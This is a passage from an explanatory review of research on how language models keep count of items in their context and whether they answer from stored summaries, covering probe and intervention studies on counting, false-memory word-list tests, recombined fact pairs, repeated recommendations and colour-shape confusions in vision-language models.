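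Changing the representations of the items themselves worked better. From a chosen item onwards, the researchers adjusted the part of each item's representation that varies with the count, as if up to eight more or eight fewer items had gone by. In three of the six models, the answer moved accordingly, most strongly in Gemma-4-26B, where it moved by about half an item for each item of adjustment. The effect appeared only in middle layers, and most control changes of the same size in a random direction did little. In the other three models the answer barely moved, though those models may use the count in layers that the researchers did not test. Beyond the counting limit, the adjustment had almost no effect in any model.

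So three of these models use count information located at the items. For the other three, there is evidence only that a probe can read this information.

### Right counts behind wrong answers

Several studies have found that the correct length of a short list can be read from a model's internal activations even when the model miscounts the list. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models 520 lists of 3 to 15 common words. OLMo-2-32B gave the right length for 30% of the lists, while a probe on its last layer gave it for 96%. Across the seven models, the probes were right in 85 to 96% of the cases where the model was wrong. When the researchers trained the probes on shuffled counts, this figure dropped to about 7%.

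On one set of lists, Qwen2.5-32B counted correctly every time with ten words but only 5% of the time with eleven. It tended to give even answers when the count was odd, while Llama usually answered too low. These errors did not seem to come from attention weights becoming too diluted to track the words, since that should make a list of eleven only slightly harder than a list of ten.

Ait Hou and colleagues also trained probes to read the number that the model was about to give. When the model answered wrongly, these probes identified its answer only 40 to 76% of the time, even though the model takes at least the first digit of its answer from the representation they read. Probes were thus better at reading a count that the model did not report than the one it did, so a probe's accuracy is a poor indicator of what the model uses.

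If the model had the right count and a single faulty step kept it out of the answer, repairing that step should correct the wrong answers and leave the right ones alone. Scaling the output of a late feed-forward network corrected 20 to 25% of the targeted errors in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma-2-27B, which makes the same odd-to-even mistake. Applying the change more broadly in Qwen corrected 84 answers but made 182 right answers wrong.

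*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a late feed-forward network overwrites a correct count. Venkatesh asked five small models to count ten repetitions of "apple". Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Probes read the count almost perfectly from the representations of the models that failed. To find where the wrong number arose, Venkatesh used the *logit lens*, which applies the output layer to an earlier layer's representation to show what the model would output if it stopped there. In the failing models, a feed-forward network 85 to 93% of the way through the model produced the wrong number.

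But in Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens already gave 12 just before that network, whether the list had 8 words or 15. A probe could read the right count, but it was not yet in a form the output layer could use. Disabling the network did not correct the answer at any list length the model had gotten wrong. For lists of 12 and 15 words, it changed the answer from 8 to 16.

The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B is better. Venkatesh replaced the network's output with its average on lists of different words. The model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words. Each answer is within one of the correct count, whereas the intact model answered 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words. An approximate count seems to have been available inside the model. However, each result comes from a single list, and the probes were trained on only 13 lists in which the count rose exactly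 in step with the length.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models counted letters in a word. With true counts of one, two or three, the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, but probes at the word's last token were right more than 80% of the time in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, so some of the information was lost before reaching the position where the model forms its answer. The final layer then favoured the model's habitual answer, "1".

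The researchers measured this late shift only in cases where the model ended up wrong. A wrong answer must overtake the right one by the last layer in all such cases, so selecting only them could produce part of the apparent suppression. Letter counts are also weak evidence about memory for a context, because the model must have learned in training how each token is spelled.

### Turning internal activity into numbers and words

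The logit lens is a simple way to translate a model's internal activity into text. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was too noisy to be reliable for counts, which is a reason for caution about the two studies that depend on it. The researchers instead built a tool called CountScope. It inserts the representation of one list item into a short prompt, in place of a placeholder word, followed by a question about how many items there are. The model's remaining layers then produce a number.

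Unlike a probe, CountScope is not trained on the right answers, so a correct number shows that the representation contains the count in a form the model can use, at least in the new prompt.

When the items in a list were identical, Qwen2.5-7B usually gave an item's position correctly. The correct number had a probability of at least 0.94 for the first seven items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. When the items were different, the probability fell to 0.69 for the fourth item and 0.26 for the sixth. From the sixth item onwards, the most likely answer was five. The model kept a precise count of up to nine identical items, but only a vague count of different items after the first few. Reviews also differ from one another, and they are far longer than the words in these lists.

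Of these tools, CountScope comes closest to reading a stored summary directly, but Hasani and colleagues used it only for small counts. To adapt it to the hotel manager's file, a researcher could take the representation of the full stop after the last review and insert it into a prompt such as "Most of the guests were". If the completion followed the balance of reviews in the original file, that one token would contain an overall impression. The researcher could also insert the same representation into prompts about single reviews to see whether it contained the individual items.

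### A running total that overrides the items

Hasani and colleagues also tested where the count is stored. They put the question after the list, so the model processed the items before it was asked to count them. Setting the last item's representation to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.95, compared with only 0.03 for the tokens of the question. The model had therefore computed the total while processing the list, and stored it mainly at the last item. It also relied on commas and other separators to keep count.

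In another experiment, the researchers copied the model's internal activity on the last few items of one list into the first few items of another. The count at the next item then continued from the first list instead of matching the item's actual position in the second.

Dai and Fan found that such a running total can determine the final answer. Suppose a model reads 20 items, and researchers replace its internal activity at the last eight items with activity from the end of a 28-item string. The text still shows 20 items. The researchers then add five more and ask for the total. The model should answer 33 if it continues from a stored total, but about 25 if it counts the items when asked, because most of the original record is intact.

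GPT-OSS-20B gave the answer predicted by the transplanted total in 10 of 13 new cases, Gemma-4-26B in 9 of 20, and GPT-OSS-120B in 7 of 18. For Gemma-4-26B, the researchers had to replace 12 items. Transplants from strings of the same length didn't change the answers in GPT-OSS-20B or Gemma-4-26B. In GPT-OSS-20B, replacing four items or fewer had no effect, so the total is spread over several items rather than stored at the last one.

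For totals of identical items, these results favour the summary-route explanation over the hidden-items explanation, at least in these models. The models form a running total as they read, and changing that total can change the answer even when the text stays the same. But the experiments do not show that the total would remain if the model lost access to the items, and they used strings short enough for the models to count correctly.

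Scattered facts may be harder to count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) hid between one and ten facts in long texts. A simple readout at the point of answering identified the number of facts at most 67.5% of the time in a Qwen model and 57% in a Gemma model. Both figures are well above the 10% expected from guessing, but readouts from short lists were much more reliable.

A second task in Dai and Fan's study separates a summary from the events behind it. The model reads that three to five objects are in certain places and that some of them then swap places. To say where an object is now, it has to combine all the swaps that affected it. Gemma-4-26B, answering immediately, could always report what the last swap was, but it soon lost track of the result. With three objects, it gave the location of an object that had just moved correctly this often:

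| Number of swaps | Correct location | Last swap reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 100% |

The researchers then used pairs of two-swap stories that differed only in the first swap. The second swap was worded identically in both stories, and they replaced the model's internal activity there with activity from the other story. When asked about the objects whose locations differed, the model gave the other story's location 42% of the time, compared with 22% when they put the original activity back as a control. The activity at the second swap had therefore carried part of a summary of what came before. Replacing it did not affect the model's recall of the first swap, which the model still reported correctly in every case.

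The effect disappeared when the model could reason in writing. In 38 of 39 cases, it retraced the swaps and gave the right location. Similarly, a hotel manager who asks the model to tally the reviews, rather than estimate immediately, gives it a chance to correct a mistaken impression if it can still read the reviews.

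## False memories and mixed-up items as signs of a stored summary

If a model answers from a summary, its mistakes should fit the summary. Suppose the hotel manager asks whether any guest complained about slow check-in, and none did. A model that kept only the fact that the hotel was badly run might answer yes, but it should still answer no when asked about a complaint that would be implausible at any hotel. A model that kept the topics and room numbers but not which went with which might report that the guest in room 412 complained about cold soup, when that complaint came from room 203 and the guest in 412 had lost an umbrella.

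These errors show that items are missing only if the model also does poorly on real items. The standard correction for guessing applies here too, with the share of fitting invented items that the model accepts as the guessing rate. The share *r* of items that it remembers exactly is then

*r* = (real items accepted − invented items accepted)/(1 − invented items accepted)

A model that accepts 85% of real complaints and 81% of invented ones that fit with them remembers about 21% of the real complaints. If it accepts 100% of the real complaints and 81% of the invented ones, the formula gives an *r* of 100%, and its false memories are not evidence that it forgot any of the real ones.

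### The themed-list test

Psychologists produce such errors with the *Deese-Roediger-McDermott test*. Participants study a list of words such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", all associated with "sleep", which is not on the list. When asked later, many say that it was. According to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a review of this research, four or five related words are enough to cause the error, and warning people reduces it but does not eliminate it. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites an experiment in which people said they had studied 81% of the unlisted words that, like "sleep", were the theme of a list. Other studies found rates nearer 55% or 70%.

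Language models make this error much less often. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models on psychologists' working-memory tasks in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, and a 2025 version of the paper included themed word lists. Gemma 9B, a small Google model, correctly rejected 100% of the unrelated unseen words but only 79.8% of the unseen theme words. Larger models made almost no such errors. The published version omits the word lists, but it shows that Gemma-2-9B could repeat 50 digits in order with 99% accuracy, while people typically manage about seven. A model that remembers items this well is unlikely to retain a summary of a list without also remembering its items.

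Cao and colleagues report false memories. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, study eight themed lists of 15 words each and then label 48 words as old or new. It labelled every studied word old (an *r* of 100%), along with 11.4% of the theme words and 5.3% of the other unseen words. Only eight of the test words were themes of lists it had studied, so the difference of about six percentage points is about half a word per test. Solving arithmetic problems between study and test made no difference to its recognition of studied words, as one would expect when the lists are still in the context.

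Two smaller models that took the same test, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every theme word. *The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B about each theme word directly after a single 15-word list, and that model also rejected them all.

Model size does not explain these differences. Gemma 9B made more errors than larger models in one study, but GPT-4.1 made more errors than two much smaller models in another. The number of words to remember may matter, since GPT-4.1 had 120 and Qwen only 15, but Mistral and Llama also had 120 and made no errors.

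The form of the question may also matter. Qwen answered yes or no about one word, while GPT-4.1 had to sort 48 words, and some of its errors involved words unrelated to any list it had been shown. Those errors look more like occasional slips than the effect of a stored summary. Cao and colleagues also told the models to act as participants in a memory experiment. The lists come from a famous study that GPT-4.1's training data very probably covered, so the model could have imitated a forgetful human, or recognised the trick and avoided it.

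New lists would remove that last problem. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* describes software that generates them using numbers that represent the meanings of words. A tester could give the same new lists to all the models and vary list length and the form of the question separately.

### Real parts in false pairs

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 32 facts, each placing a person in a location, then asked it to distinguish true pairs from pairs that recombined people and locations from different facts. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% when each person and location appeared in one fact to 91.5% when each appeared in two.

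A larger experiment replaced the people and places with made-up names for objects and locations, so that the model could not rely on general knowledge. Each name appeared in between 1 and 20 facts. The model read 980 facts in random order and then judged all of them along with 980 recombined pairs, and the researchers ran this five times with new names. The last row below applies the formula for *r*:

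| | Each name in 1 fact | Each name in 20 facts |
|---|---|---|
| True pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Recombined pairs accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Share of true pairs remembered (*r*) | 96% | 97% |

False acceptance tripled, but the estimated share of true pairs that the model remembered did not fall.

The 52.5% figure needs caution. Twenty objects and twenty locations make only 400 pairs, and the model had studied all of them at that level. The recombined pairs must therefore have included names from other levels or repeated pairs the model had studied. Unstudied pairs remained at three facts per name, where false acceptance began to rise, so the trend does not depend on the highest level.

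The test also caused errors. All the questions went into one context, and false acceptance rose from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280. By then the context contained more than 800 false pairs from earlier questions. Cao and colleagues mixed the levels randomly, so this rise does not explain the difference between the columns.

Cao and colleagues measured evidence as the logarithm of the odds that the model gave to "old" over "new". The average for true pairs rose from 6.6 to 8.3 as each name appeared in more facts. This does not fit one of the two theories of human memory they consider, which predicts that the evidence should weaken because a name's activation divides among all the facts that contain it.

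According to the other theory, *global matching*, a pair seems familiar to the extent that it matches all the studied facts taken together. If each name appears in *n* facts, a recombined pair shares a name with 2*n* of them, which is two facts when *n* is 1 and 40 when *n* is 20. False pairs should therefore seem more familiar as *n* grows, even though the true facts are all still available. Consistent with this, the average log-odds for recombined pairs rose from −4.7 to about 0.

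Global matching adds up evidence from individual facts when a question is asked. If the model does this, its false memories and mixed-up items fit the hidden-items explanation better than the idea that it stored a summary in advance.

If a model mixes up which opinion goes with which topic, its reports of how often the two occur together would suffer, but its reports of how often each occurs need not. Suppose 70 of 100 reviews are negative and 40 are about the staff. A model that often attaches the wrong topic to a review can still get both of those shares right. But if it paired topics and opinions at random, it would report that 28% of the reviews are both negative and about the staff, even if the true figure were 40%. Testers could therefore look for mixed-up items by comparing a model's errors on single shares with its errors on combinations.

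### Suggesting what is already on the list

A model might also recommend something the user has just listed. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2025) gave shuffled lists with one item removed to six leading models from mid-2024 and asked for the missing item. For "5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4" the answer is 2. Most models did well with fewer than 128 numbers, but beyond 256 their accuracy fell and they repeated numbers from the list much more often. In a second task, the models read a list of films someone had watched and had to suggest one that wasn't on it. Sileo reports that repetition becomes a problem from about 100 items.

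A model that remembered a user's taste but not the titles would sometimes recommend films the user had already seen, because a film that suits the user may well be one of those. The number task is weak evidence for this kind of memory, because its list contains every number in the range except one. Any wrong answer within the range is therefore a repetition, so the rise in repetitions mostly reflects the fall in accuracy.

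Repetitions of films also become more likely on longer lists because more of the films a model might name are already listed. Sileo used people who had watched more than 2,048 films. A random guess from 2,048 of one person's films would repeat a listed one about 6% of the time with 128 films on the list, and 50% of the time with 1,024. Famous films raise these figures because they are more likely both to be listed and to be guessed. A repetition rate is evidence that a model cannot recall the listed titles only if it is compared with the rate for a model that sees a short description of the user's taste instead of the list.

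The models could also still recognize some of the items they repeated. When Sileo asked Llama-3-8B directly whether a given number was in the list, it was right at least 75% of the time for lists of fewer than 1,024 numbers. Corrected for guessing, that accuracy means it knew the answer for at least half of them. A question that names an item gives attention heads something to match in the list. In Qwen3-4B, attention focused on the named number when it was in the list and spread across the list when it was not.

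To suggest something new, a model has to come up with a candidate and check it against every item, without a cue in the question for which item to look for. Sileo argues that models fail at this check. If so, the repetitions resemble recall failures that a cue can repair, rather than a sign that only a summary is left. Training Llama-3-8B on 500 lists of numbers helped with similar lists, but not with longer ones or other kinds of item.

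### Purple stars, blue hearts and purple hearts

Models that process images can combine the colour of one object with the shape of another. Psychologists call such errors *illusory conjunctions* when people make them after a brief glimpse. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed three models images of 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. The models wrongly answered yes more often when the image contained objects that shared a feature with the missing one, such as a purple star and a blue heart.

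The researchers related these errors to the models' internal representations. For each combination, such as "purple heart", they averaged a model's internal activity over images containing only that object and subtracted the average over all images. This gave a direction in the model's activity that represents the combination. They then measured how much the direction for the object in question overlapped with that of the most similar object in the image. When they grouped the images by overlap, groups with more overlap had lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.88 for absent objects and −0.90 to −0.97 for present ones.

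Correlations between group averages look stronger than those between single answers. An image with more shapes is also more likely to contain a close match, so the number of shapes could explain part of the effect.

Savietto and colleagues showed that the models use these directions. While the models processed photographs of real objects, the researchers replaced the part of their activity that pointed towards one colour with an equal amount pointing towards another. The three models then reported the new colour in 85 to 96% of attempts. For combinations of colour and shape, the same method succeeded in 78% of attempts with Qwen2.5-VL, 75% with Gemma 3 and 36% with InternVL2.5. But the researchers did not test whether reducing the overlap between two directions reduces errors, so the link between overlap and errors is still a correlation.

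The errors do not fit a stored summary well. A model that kept only an inventory of the colours and shapes in an image might report a purple heart that was absent, but it would never miss one that was present, because the inventory would include both "purple" and "heart". In the experiment, similar objects also made the models miss objects that were present. Overlapping representations explain both kinds of error, because they make a purple heart harder to tell from similar objects, whether or not one is there.

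GPT-4.1, by contrast, accepted more false pairs when tested with recombined ones, but didn't miss more true pairs. "Mixing up features" can therefore describe at least two failures, and a tester needs the errors on both present and absent items to tell them apart.

### False memories from word association alone

Even a strong themed-list effect would not show that a model had stored a summary. According to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, people can falsely remember a word such as "sleep" because each studied word activates it and they later fail to check where that activation came from. This error requires only associations between words, not a separate memory of the list's gist.

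A very simple program makes the same error. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) used an existing language tool to convert each word in 24 published lists into a vector, a series of numbers that represents its meaning. The program accepted a test word if its vector was similar enough to those of the studied words. With the cut-off set to reject every unrelated word, it accepted 14 of the 24 theme words (58.3%).

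That is close to the human figure of about 55%, but the match is probably a coincidence. In *The Price of Meaning*, a second program built on a different language tool accepted only 5 of 24 (20.8%).

*The Price of Meaning* also gives a short proof of why such programs accept theme words. Suppose a program scores each word by a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector, and the vector of "sleep" is a weighted average of the vectors of the studied words:

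*c* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where the weights *a*ᵢ are not negative and add up to 1

The score of "sleep" is then the same weighted average of the studied words' scores:

score(*c*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ score(*x*ᵢ)

The score for "sleep" is an average of the studied words' scores, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Any cut-off that accepts all the studied words must therefore also accept "sleep". For example, if "bed" scores 0.90 and "tired" scores 0.86, a word halfway between them scores 0.88.

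Real theme words are only approximately such averages. At the cut-off the researchers used, the first program rejected ten of the 24 theme words. If the approximation is good, the program must also have rejected, or only just accepted, at least one studied word from each of those ten lists. A program that errs in this way also has trouble with studied words, unlike GPT-4.1.

The proof does not apply to systems that can check for an exact match. A keyword search made no false-memory errors, though it agreed with a search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries. Qwen2.5-7B also made none with the list in its context, although Ray Barman and colleagues report that similarity between its internal representations did not separate the theme words from the studied words.

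They credit explicit reasoning for Qwen's success, but attention heads that match a token to an earlier copy could produce the same result without any reasoning. In either case, the overlap inside Qwen did not lead to errors. Overlapping representations therefore make false memories possible, but a model that can still access the exact words will not necessarily have them.

Of the systems tested, the two similarity-based programs in *The Price of Meaning* come closest to answering from the gist of a list without its items. They compared each test word with the average of the studied words, so their answers depended on the whole list rather than on whether it contained that exact word. But they are not language models answering from a context, and they had not lost the words, since each studied word still had its own vector. Among the language models, Gemma 9B comes closest, with errors on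 about a fifth of theme words, but its near-perfect memory for digits suggests that it had not lost the items either.

False memories also cannot show which explanation is right. A model would accept "sleep" if it had stored only the theme, if it compared the word with every studied word when asked, or if it retained only "bed" and "tired". To separate these explanations, a tester would need a model that has demonstrably lost most of the list. One option is a model with a heavily compressed memory like those of Deng and colleagues, which lost most planted items.

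The tester could give such a model 15-word lists in which either 3 or 12 words belong to a theme, and check that it can recall only the same three theme words from both. If the model more often accepted a theme word that wasn't on the list when 12 words fit the theme, the three recalled words could not explain the difference. Information from words it could no longer report must have affected its answer, though this could still have happened through word association.
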